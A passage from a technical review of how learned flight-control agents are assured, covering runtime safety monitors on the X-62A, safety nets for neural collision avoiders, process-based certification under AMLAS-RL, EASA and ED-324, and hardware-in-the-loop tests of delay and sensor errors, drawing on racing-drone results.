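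Suppose an agent flies 100 independent test points without an accident, and the monitor trips four times. The agent and monitor together had no failures, so the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate is about 3 per cent. Without the monitor, the agent might have had anywhere from zero to four accidents. If each trip prevented an accident, the upper bound on the agent's own failure rate is about 9 per cent. Engineers could restart the simulator from the moment of each trip to see what the agent would have done, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy near the aircraft's limits, where it may be least accurate.

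Pilot takeovers also differ from automatic trips because they depend on judgement. A pilot may take over because a manoeuvre looks wrong, and a cautious pilot will do so more often than a bold one. A trip follows a fixed rule, so engineers can compare trip rates between agents flown under the same limits. Automatic trips could therefore have occurred in the 2023 dogfights even though no pilot took over. The Air Force did not give a trip count in its announcements of the flights, and Gray described a trip without saying whether an AI agent caused it. A regulator could estimate the first factor in the multiplication from the number of trips, the flight hours and the limits involved.

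Engineers can see what the agent does next if the monitor records without intervening. In the Have Raider tests on the same aircraft, an automatic system recorded when it would have acted to prevent a mid-air collision, while the safety pilot remained responsible for preventing one. Those tests used a conventional controller, but the method would also suit a learned agent, as long as the pilot has time to step in.

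The monitor is hard to test in normal operation because a good agent rarely requires it to intervene. If it had to intervene once every 10 hours, testers would need 300,000 hours to observe the 30,000 interventions without a failure that would support a failure rate of one in 10,000. Testers therefore have to deliberately create situations that require the monitor to intervene.

Singletary and colleagues did this on the X-62A in September 2024. Their monitor, Guardrails, blends two commands instead of switching between them:

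command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The weight λ is close to 0 when that manoeuvre would leave plenty of room and rises to 1 as the room runs out. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-forces. The aircraft stayed within its permitted heights and airspace but exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g.

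The overshoot happened because the real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model inside Guardrails, so the monitor had its own sim-to-real gap. Its mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and engineers must add a margin to cover the difference. The researchers count all 14 test points as successes, but 14 independent successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. A learned agent may also approach a limit in ways that a human pilot would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network under a related monitor, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

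HAVE HOLIDAYS was flown on the real aircraft in April 2026, alongside the infrared intercepts. Kohler reports that engineers installed a third party's AI agent and tested new "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. This could be an important test of the argument for monitors, because a certifier would like the same rules to work on any developer's agent. But neither Kohler nor Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, describes the rules or says how often they intervened or whether they always worked.

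### Networks small enough to check

Some recovery functions are too complicated for a few lines of code. ACAS X, a new family of systems for avoiding mid-air collisions, looks up its advice in a table that needs at least 4 GB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. Researchers have compressed the table into small neural networks, but if a network reproduces the table imperfectly, its advice could turn a pilot towards the other aircraft.

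Formal verification can rule out some such errors by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) review results for these networks in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. Others proved that simplified networks avoid collisions in a mathematical model of the encounter. These guarantees cover only selected properties and do not show that a network always gives the same advice as the table. The computation Reluplex needs also grows exponentially with the size of the network.

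Christensen and colleagues checked their networks against every entry in two simplified tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software checks this store, called a safety net, before it uses the network.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct on its own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
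| Total size with safety net | 5 MB | 234 MB |

The combined system matches the table in every listed situation even if the network is poor, though a worse network requires a larger store. The guarantee does not cover situations between the listed ones, which the software rounds to the nearest listed one. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered continuous ranges, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in an encounter. The full versions of ACAS X are also much larger, with up to about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the table.

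Safety nets could make a learned collision avoider dependable enough to serve as a recovery function. They would not work for most of the agents that need a monitor, because they depend on a table of correct moves, and nobody has one for a dogfight. Even listing the situations would be impossible. The racing drone Swift takes 31 inputs, so even ten values for each would give 10³¹ combinations.

### Hazards without a simple limit

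A safety monitor can catch only mistakes that break a measurable limit, and some of the worst mistakes break none. An agent could stay within all 200 limits on the X-62A while attacking the wrong aircraft or following a decoy into an ambush.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests monitors against faults that make a car skip a required checkpoint or enter a forbidden zone, often while still driving safely. A monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these mission failures. One that checked the current state of the mission detected 41 per cent of them, but only 44 per cent of missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. Detecting a fault after the car has missed its checkpoint may be too late to save the mission. The paper therefore proposes a monitor that predicts where each command will lead and rejects those that would break the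 mission's rules.

Relying on a safety monitor makes sense when someone can write down the rule it must enforce. "Do not enter this zone" is precise, and a monitor can check it well in advance. "Do not attack a friendly aircraft" is equally clear, but the monitor must first identify which aircraft are friendly. If the identification system is wrong, the agent and monitor may make the same mistake. A monitor that could assess the whole tactical situation independently might be as complex as the agent and as hard to certify.

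Designers can also keep such decisions away from the agent. In the Gripen E flights, Centaur signalled to the pilot when to fire. This arrangement prevents the agent from firing on its own, but the pilot still has to recognise bad advice, possibly within seconds. Where neither a monitor nor a person can reliably catch a mistake, ASTM's coverage rule would keep the agent out of that situation. A regulator who wanted to allow the agent there anyway would need evidence about the agent itself, including how its developers specified, trained and checked it.

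## The case for judging the whole development process, and the aviation rules that do so

Regulators certify ordinary flight software by examining how its developers worked, without waiting for billions of hours of testing. The developers must write down what the software has to do, trace the code to those requirements and test each one. The worse a failure would be, the more evidence they must produce. Supporters of process-based assurance want regulators to treat learned agents in a similar way. They argue that flights, simulations and safety monitors all leave gaps in the evidence, so regulators should also examine how developers set the requirements, built the simulator, chose the reward, ran the training and checked the result.

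The existing software rules don't transfer easily to neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why from the point of view of two helicopter makers and an avionics company. Nobody can trace a network's millions of weights to written requirements. Coverage checks, which confirm that tests have exercised every part of a program, also lose their value. Every neuron plays some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

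### A safety argument in six stages

In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues published AMLAS-RL, a method for building a safety case for agents trained by reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS-RL adapts an earlier method for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. Each stage of AMLAS-RL produces evidence and a written argument to support the safety case.

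| Stage | Evidence the developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the machine, its surroundings and the agent's job, with the safety requirements the agent must meet |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can build and test against |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the training data or simulator, a report justifying them, and plans for training, testing and verification |
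| 4. Learning | The agent, a log of design choices including the reward, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the agent inside the complete machine, and a log of its errors |

Developers settle the requirements before they build anything, and a failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one. They don't see the independent team's verification plan during development, so they cannot train the agent to pass it.

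The second stage is harder for an agent than for, say, an image classifier, whose wrong answers engineers can count. A single turn of the steering wheel is rarely safe or unsafe on its own, because its effect depends on what the agent does next. Imrie and colleagues therefore want engineers to judge whole sequences of actions. As an agent controls more of a machine, its requirements also become more like those of the whole machine.

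The third stage is where the simulator comes under examination. The older method checks a set of training data for four properties, and since a simulator generates an agent's training data, AMLAS-RL applies them to the simulator and the way developers use it:

- **Accuracy:** the simulator must reproduce how the real machine and its surroundings behave.
- **Completeness:** it must adequately cover the environment in which the machine will operate.
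- **Relevance:** the inputs it gives the agent must mirror those the deployed machine will supply.
- **Balance:** the training plan must make the agent explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

These checks could have caught both faults in the interceptor aircraft. The mismatch in data rates was a failure of relevance, and the training runs that stopped at the target were a failure of completeness. But someone would have had to measure the real data link first, and a checklist can't guarantee that anyone will think to do so. AMLAS-RL also lets developers decide how accurate a simulator has to be, although they must justify their choice.

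### The worked example

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that takes 48 range readings as input and outputs two wheel speeds. It must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The first stage produces three requirements. On at least 60 per cent of missions, the vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide on no more than 10 per cent of missions.

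The developers planned an initial 500 practice runs, with everything placed at random. The agent is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and receives a small penalty for each step in an unsafe zone and one a hundred times larger for a collision. The developers then ran 1,000 tests. The independent team ran 500 more, followed by 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also used another 5,000 runs to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, and checked the requirements against that model.

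| Test | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 | At most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent random tests | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle seemed to meet all three requirements until the independent team started it near the obstacle, where it missed two of them. Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to return to the third stage and reconsider their plans. These misses are a good reason to have someone other than the developers choose some of the tests.

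The numbers themselves are less convincing. With 1,000 tests, the standard error on the 60.2 per cent is about 1.5 points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. The shortfall near the obstacle, 2.4 points with a standard error of 3.1, could also be due to chance. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the reported figure is an average. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5, well within the limit, even though half the missions broke it.

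Two of the paper's formulas also contain slips. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formal property meant to check arrivals uses the code for a collision, so it would require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results make sense only if the software used the intended versions. Such slips are common in research papers, but they show why a regulator can't trust the documents that a careful process produces until someone has compared them with the code that ran.

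The example also leaves out the hardest question for a simulation-trained agent, which is whether the simulator is accurate. Imrie and colleagues assume that theirs captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. They also cite a 2024 safety case for a learned controller on a real model car, but it covered a controller that was already finished and used only three stages of the older method.

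### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA, the European regulator, calls this approach learning assurance. In the definition Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, it means all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, copes with new situations and tolerates disturbances.

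Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V. They work down one side from the requirements for the whole system to individual pieces of software and hardware, then up the other side, testing each piece and finally the whole. EASA adds a second V for learning, which turns the diagram into a W. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define what the learned component must do and the conditions in which it must do it.
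2. They collect and check the data for training and testing.
3. They train the model, then verify it on data it has not seen.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. They verify the converted model, install it and test the complete system.

The middle of the W separates errors in learning from errors in installation. An agent may perform well on the developers' machines but worse on a small flight computer that handles numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can check whether the agent performs the same on both only once the model is running within the larger system, because tests of individual software and hardware items can't show this.

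The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024 to prepare for future rules, sets out detailed objectives, several of which apply directly to simulation. Applicants must identify the hardware and software they used for training. If they want their training tools to count as evidence, they must also qualify them, which means showing that the tools are dependable enough for the purpose. EASA would prefer applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. That is difficult for the developer of a fighter agent, whose main evidence may be billions of runs in the simulator where the agent was trained.

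Another objective calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to check it. For a model tested on n independent examples, one simple limit, which holds with 95 per cent confidence, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 examples, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. But the formula assumes that new data come from the same source as the test examples. If all 10,000 came from a simulator, the formula bounds the agent's error rate only in that simulator, not in the aircraft.

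Christensen and colleagues add that EASA wants evidence of stable behaviour across all the declared conditions, including rare combinations, and that no finite set of tests can prove a model correct over a very large range of inputs. Mathematical proof can fill part of the gap for small networks, as it did for the collision-avoidance networks. For larger ones, developers have to work out their own methods. *MLEAP*, an EASA-backed research project, studied how to measure whether data are representative and whether a model will cope with new inputs, and EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its proposed pipeline as a practical version of the W. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats how to meet the objectives as an open question, because EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes to use.

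### Which rules cover these agents?

Most of this guidance assumes supervised learning, where an engineer can, for example, hold back some labelled photographs of runways and count how many a model gets wrong. A dogfight has no list of correct moves to score an agent against. The agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, so a test on a fixed set of recorded situations would miss many that it could encounter.

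EASA has begun to address this with a proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August. The new issue also covers Level 3, "advanced automation", the highest of EASA's levels of AI. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it can act by itself under a person's oversight, roughly as agents have flown with a safety pilot on board. At Level 3, the person may be far away or absent, as with an uncrewed fighter, although EASA's rules don't cover military aircraft.

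mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and wants developers to declare the conditions in which the system may operate and to control the remaining uncertainty. The first half of the W covers training scenarios as well as data. The proposal also allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world experience before anyone depends on it. An AI that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, but never where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects.

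The concept paper is guidance, and the formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal for them on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal is due to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

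Industry is writing its own standard, which European and American regulators could both accept. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International call it ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. The first draft they put to an SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), and at that time they hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

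The first issue won't cover the agents in the fighter trials, even if it appears on time, because it applies only to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. It also covers nothing above level C on aviation's scale of development assurance, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. An agent whose failure could crash an airliner would normally belong at level A. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and plans to publish by 30 June 2027 a study of what the standard lacks for agents trained that way.

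### The American approach

The FAA is learning from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, favours starting with low-risk uses and with models that stop learning before they enter service. Where existing rules don't fit, the applicant and the FAA use an "issue paper" to agree on what evidence the FAA will accept instead.

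Collins Aerospace used this route for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company documented the network's design, its intended conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. The function is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. The case is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it gives little indication of what the FAA would require of an agent that moves the controls.

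The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how fully the data cover the valid inputs. These properties are sensible to measure, but one of them, agreement with the expected output in the data, has no obvious meaning for an agent that learned by trial and error, so developers would have to replace it with something like the rate at which whole flights break a safety requirement.

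### Military aircraft

In 2024, James Valpiani said there was no civil or military path to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. That is now partly out of date on the civil side, where regulators have started to describe one. The military side is harder to judge. The US armed services certify their own aircraft, using a shared Department of Defense handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516. They can also approve restricted test flights without certifying a design for general use.

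The public changes since 2024 mainly concern testing. The Department of Defense has issued its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, and agents have moved from the X-62A to standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. Neither is a finding that an agent is airworthy without a test crew. The Gripen E's certificate covers only the aircraft.

A military may reasonably accept risks that a civil regulator would refuse, especially with no crew on board. It would still need to know how large those risks are, and a record of good development practice cannot measure them directly.

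### Does a good process make failures rare?

Critics of process-based assurance can point out that it never produces a failure rate. Two teams could follow all six stages of AMLAS-RL, keep perfect records and still produce agents that crash at very different rates. A regulator couldn't learn from the training logs whether an agent fails once in a thousand flights or once in a million.

Supporters can reply that aviation doesn't calculate a failure rate for design errors in ordinary software either. Level A software has to satisfy more demanding objectives than level C software, but neither level corresponds to a probability of failure. A count of successful flights also means little without process records showing that the agent stayed the same throughout, that its developers didn't train it on the test scenarios, and that the tests represented the declared conditions. If the way engineers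 built an agent justifies some prior confidence in it, Bayesian methods can combine that confidence with the flight results.

However, the comparison with ordinary software is weaker than it looks. Regulators trust the established process partly because aircraft built under it have flown safely for decades. Learned flight agents have no such history, so nobody yet knows how closely good learning assurance correlates with safe behaviour in the air. EASA seems to recognise this. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will at first accept only supervised learning below levels A and B, and will not relax the requirements for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. The process can expose bad evidence and make good evidence easier to trust, but it can't yet replace a service record for an agent that can crash an aircraft.

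## What hardware-in-the-loop tests show about delay and sensor noise

Under EASA's W-shaped process, developers verify an agent again after converting it for the aircraft's own computer. They can do much of this on the ground with hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which that computer controls a simulated vehicle. These tests can close much of the sim-to-real gap that comes from computers, data links and actuators, but not the part that comes from air, light, weather and other people, because the rig still simulates them.

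### How a rig works

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes a rig for small drones, which connects a real flight controller, sensors and actuators to a simulation. Rigs for larger vehicles follow the same plan:

1. Engineers load the frozen agent onto the computer that will go into the vehicle.
2. A second computer simulates the vehicle and its surroundings in real time. If it needs more than a millisecond to calculate a millisecond of flight, the run is invalid, because the agent gets extra time to respond.
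3. The rig turns the simulated state into sensor signals. It can inject them electrically, as the voltages or data packets that a sensor would send, or present them to the real sensor, for example by turning a gyroscope on a motorised table or putting a screen in front of a camera.
4. The agent's commands drive real actuators, such as the motors that move control surfaces. The rig measures how they move and passes the result to the simulator, which calculates the next moment of flight.
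5. Engineers inject faults by cutting a wire, freezing a reading, or dropping and delaying data packets.
6. The rig records the time of every signal and command on one clock, so engineers can see how long each response took.

In a software-in-the-loop test, by contrast, the agent's program runs in a simulated world without the vehicle's hardware. This is cheaper and can run faster than real time, but the only delays are those that engineers add or that the test computer happens to cause. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test self-driving systems, one participant noted that models may behave differently after engineers convert and shrink them for a vehicle's limited computer. *Air Learning* (2019) found that the difference between the training computer and the onboard one changed a drone's flight time by 38 per cent. Training with an added delay that mimicked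 the onboard computer cut this to under 0.5 per cent.

Drone researchers also use "hardware in the loop" for tests that are closer to live ones. In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a real drone flies while a simulator generates the images its camera would capture. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls the equivalent test of a car "vehicle in the loop".

| Test | What is real | What engineers simulate |
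|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The agent's program | Hardware delays, sensors, actuators, vehicle and surroundings |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, sometimes with sensors and actuators | The vehicle's motion and its surroundings |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, in motion | Some or all of the surroundings |

By these definitions, the Have Remy flights, which used simulated missiles, were vehicle-in-the-loop tests. Agents in Air Combat Evolution were tested in software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before they flew, according to Search.

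### Why delay makes a vehicle unstable

Suppose that a gust sets an aircraft's nose bobbing up and down once a second, and that the agent's corrections take effect 100 milliseconds late. Each correction is then a tenth of a cycle behind the motion it should oppose. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle:

phase loss in degrees = 360 × frequency × delay

In this case the delay costs 360 × 1 × 0.1 = 36 degrees. The same delay does more harm to faster motions:

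| Delay | Loss at 0.5 hertz | Loss at 1 hertz | Loss at 5 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 4° | 7° | 36° |
| 40 milliseconds | 7° | 14° | 72° |
| 100 milliseconds | 18° | 36° | 180° |
| 220 milliseconds | 40° | 79° | 396° |

Kaufmann and colleagues report a delay of 40 milliseconds for their racing drone Swift and an average of 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. The humans can still race because they know the track and anticipate what comes next.

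A control system can absorb only so much lag before its corrections start to feed the motion instead of damping it. This reserve is the phase margin. Engineers measure it at the frequency where a disturbance comes back round the control loop at its original size, and it sets the longest extra delay the system can take:

longest extra delay = phase margin ÷ (360 × frequency)

With a margin of 45 degrees at 1 hertz, another 125 milliseconds of delay makes the vehicle unstable, but at 5 hertz it takes only 25 milliseconds. The formula is exact only for a constant delay and a controller whose output is proportional to its input. A neural network is more complicated, so for a learned agent the formula is a guide to small motions around steady flight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) lists formal certification of stability among the field's open problems.

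An agent trained without delay acts as if each observation were current and its last command had already taken effect. If an aircraft is rolling at 90 degrees a second and the agent's data is 100 milliseconds old, the aircraft has rolled 9 degrees further than the data indicates. The agent therefore stops the roll too late, overshoots, and then makes the same mistake in the other direction.

To act correctly, the agent also needs to know which of its commands are still on their way. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) writes this as a longer description of the current state:

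s̃ₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …, aₜ₋ₖ)

where sₜ is the ordinary state, k is the delay in time steps and the other terms are the last k commands. An agent that issues 50 commands a second with a delay of 100 milliseconds needs its last five.

If the delay is constant, the agent can learn to work out the present state from a delayed observation and its recent commands. If the delay varies between 20 and 100 milliseconds, the same observation and commands fit several present states, and the agent can't tell which is right. Varying delay also distorts speed estimates. If a drone moving at 10 metres a second reports its position every 20 milliseconds and one report is lost, the drone moves 40 centimetres between the reports before and after the missing one. A program that assumes the usual interval will calculate a speed of 20 metres a second.

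An average delay can hide occasional late responses. If 95 per cent of responses take 30 milliseconds and 5 per cent take 230, the average is only 40. Engineers therefore need the whole distribution of delays from the timing log, and they also need to know whether late responses occur one after another.

Delay is also harder to handle when the vehicle doesn't respond predictably. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports tests on simulated running and walking bodies. When actions had predictable effects, adding a constant delay markedly reduced performance, but lengthening the delay caused little further loss. With random noise in the actions, performance kept falling as the delay grew. An agent can't infer its current state from its recent commands without knowing their effects, so a bench test of delay alone may be too easy.

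### How much delay harms trained agents

Tests with robot arms can separate the effect of old information from the effect of slow decisions. *Homeward* (2026) presents a method for restoring a robot's camera image to the view it had in training. In simulation, the researchers gave policies observations that were a quarter of a second old while the robot kept moving. Success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points without the method and by 38 to 70 points with it. When the robot instead held still for a quarter of a second while the policy computed, the success rate with the method changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 points. Almost all of the loss came from acting on old information. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it cannot avoid this loss by waiting, as a robot arm above a table can.

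Delay can be hard to diagnose in flight. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* describes 2021 field experiments in which a small aircraft's nose oscillated so badly that the researchers had to halve the controller's outputs to keep it airborne. The simulator had shown no oscillation. The researchers first suspected that the simulated air damped pitching too strongly, and cut the damping to a tenth of its original value. Then they raised the simulated delay above the 10 milliseconds used in training, and similar oscillations appeared. A new controller, trained with a delay of 100 milliseconds, almost eliminated the oscillations in flight.

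The researchers thought that 100 milliseconds was far more than the real delay, so it may also have compensated for other simulator errors. The fix worked, but a timing log would identify the cause more reliably. A bench test with the real computer and servos could have measured their part of the delay before any flight.

Much shorter delays can matter too. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a drone that changes shape to land on wheels. Its policy transferred to the hardware only after training included a 20-millisecond observation delay and the motors' response. *FlightBench* (2024) tested drone policies in a software system with about 45 milliseconds of delay. Training with random delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds improved success and progress along the course by more than 50 per cent for two methods.

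### Repairs for delay

Adding delay to the simulator is the simplest fix, and developers now often randomize it. *Crazyflow* trains a camera-guided drone with 20 to 60 milliseconds of camera delay and up to 20 milliseconds of action delay. It also gives the policy its previous command and four successive images, which help it estimate the drone's speed. The randomized range still has to include the real delay, which a bench test is well suited to measure.

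Another approach is to update old information before the agent receives it. MonoRace, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology, records when its camera took each image. Its software corrects the drone's estimated position for that moment, then applies all the motion measurements since then to estimate the current position. In a software-in-the-loop test with images 17 milliseconds late, this cut the typical position error from 28.9 to 10.3 centimetres (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026, *MonoRace*). At its top speed of 28 metres a second, the drone travels about 48 centimetres in 17 milliseconds, which is about a third of the width of a 1.5-metre gate.

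Developers can also reduce the time the agent takes to decide. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) compares planners for racing drones. One that accounted for its opponent's reactions beat a simpler planner at moderate speeds, but lost its advantage at higher speeds because it took too long to compute. A network trained to do most of that computation in advance computed about 14 times faster and beat both planners in simulation and on real drones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a large, slow policy proposes actions for a simulated robot, and a small, fast one corrects them using newer information. The pair succeeded 96.2 per cent of the time, even though the large policy's proposals were four steps late.

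### Sensor errors that random noise leaves out

The random noise in many simulators largely cancels out, because averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller. Real sensors have other kinds of error that averaging doesn't remove:

- Bias is a constant offset. If an accelerometer reads 0.1 metres per second squared too high, the position calculated from it will be wrong by 5 metres after 10 seconds and 180 metres after a minute, because the error grows as ½ × bias × time².
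- Correlated errors persist from one reading to the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.98 with the one before, 1,000 readings contain only about as much information as ten independent ones.
- Dropouts are missing readings. An agent that has never gone without an image may treat the last one as current.
- Saturation occurs when the true value exceeds the sensor's range. The reading may stick at the limit or become erratic.

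Errors also accumulate when one sensor has to replace another. If a fighter loses its GPS signal, it relies on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, according to Search.

Some failures appear only in apparently easy conditions. *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) tests controllers on a simulated small drone with 1.2 centimetres of position noise, a drifting speed estimate and a 12-millisecond radio delay. A conventional controller succeeded every time in all five scenarios. A learned controller had an average success rate of 73 per cent but failed every attempt to hover, which a test of fast flight alone would have missed. Its training had contained no examples of staying close to the target while noise made it seem to move.

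How much a hardware-in-the-loop test shows about sensor errors depends on how the rig supplies the signals. If engineers inject the signals electrically, they bypass the sensor and have to simulate its errors. If they point a real camera at a screen, the lens, exposure and electronics are real, but the screen can't reproduce direct sunlight. Similarly, a turntable can move a real accelerometer but doesn't reproduce the vibration of a damaged propeller.

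### Lessons from racing drones

Kaufmann and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2023 by measuring the errors of their drone system, Swift, in flight and adding them to the simulator. They first trained a policy in an idealised simulation. They then flew it around the track for about 50 seconds using a motion-capture system, whose fixed cameras tracked the drone precisely, and recorded the readings from the drone's own sensors.

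The researchers compared the two records to find the sensors' errors in position, speed and orientation. They fitted a statistical model to these errors so that it could generate new error histories that drifted gradually, as the real ones had in flight. They also compared the drone's measured accelerations with the simulator's predictions. To correct the simulator, they averaged the differences from the five most similar moments among the 800 to 1,000 they had recorded. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both corrections.

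The simulator also included measured models of the motors, their controller and the drop in battery voltage under load. It could predict individual motor commands to within 1 per cent. The rival methods, including the domain-randomized policy that had failed to finish a lap, did better when given the same sensor data, but only Swift finished reliably.

Fifty seconds of real data were enough because Swift would race on the same track with the same sensors. A second round of measurement and training brought almost no improvement. But Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting or the appearance of the track changes. The measured errors apply to the conditions in which they were recorded, so an aircraft that has to fly in many kinds of weather would need measurements in all of them.

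MonoRace competed under less controlled conditions in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025. (The news report *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) misdates the race to November.) The organisers supplied the drones, each with one camera and a motion sensor, and banned motion capture. MonoRace beat three human world champions, but its test and competition flights exposed two sensor faults.

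The drone's thrust reached seven times its weight, and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 g. The erratic readings ruined the position estimate, and one controller crashed in two of its first four flights. The team then changed the software to use the acceleration predicted by a model of the drone whenever the measured and predicted values differed too much. All three later flights succeeded. A drone that still crashed half the time would have a one in eight chance of completing three flights in a row, so the flights alone prove little. There is stronger evidence from running the corrected software on recordings of the crashes, where it accurately tracked the drone into the gate.

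The other fault was in the camera cable, which bent under high thrust and touched other electronics. Interference corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but two flights ended in crashes. In one crash, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through a gate and hit the next. A motionless drone on a bench might never have shown this fault, because its cable would not have bent. But once engineers know about the fault, they can replay the corrupted images on a bench to test every new version of the software.

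Bahnam and colleagues also compared real flights with 100 simulated runs of each controller. Simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted the real ones less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the vision system. A safety case needs accurate crash rates more than accurate lap times.

Racing drones have since become faster but not dependable. In January 2026, an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds in a competition in the city, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. It then lost the final 5–4 to a human pilot after hitting a gate. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera and that nearby drones could disturb the sensors. She told Dajani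 (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, that the team had trained with disturbances, but that in real races "you only discover the problems after the flight".

*End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) gives a better idea of how an agent copes with missing data. A drone had to find the viewpoint of a photograph, and it succeeded on 84 per cent of 25 real flights, although the system dropped 31 per cent of the video frames it received and the transmission delay varied. Other impressive results come from tests that avoid this problem. The drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) flew without further training on the real machine, but 42 motion-capture cameras supplied their positions.

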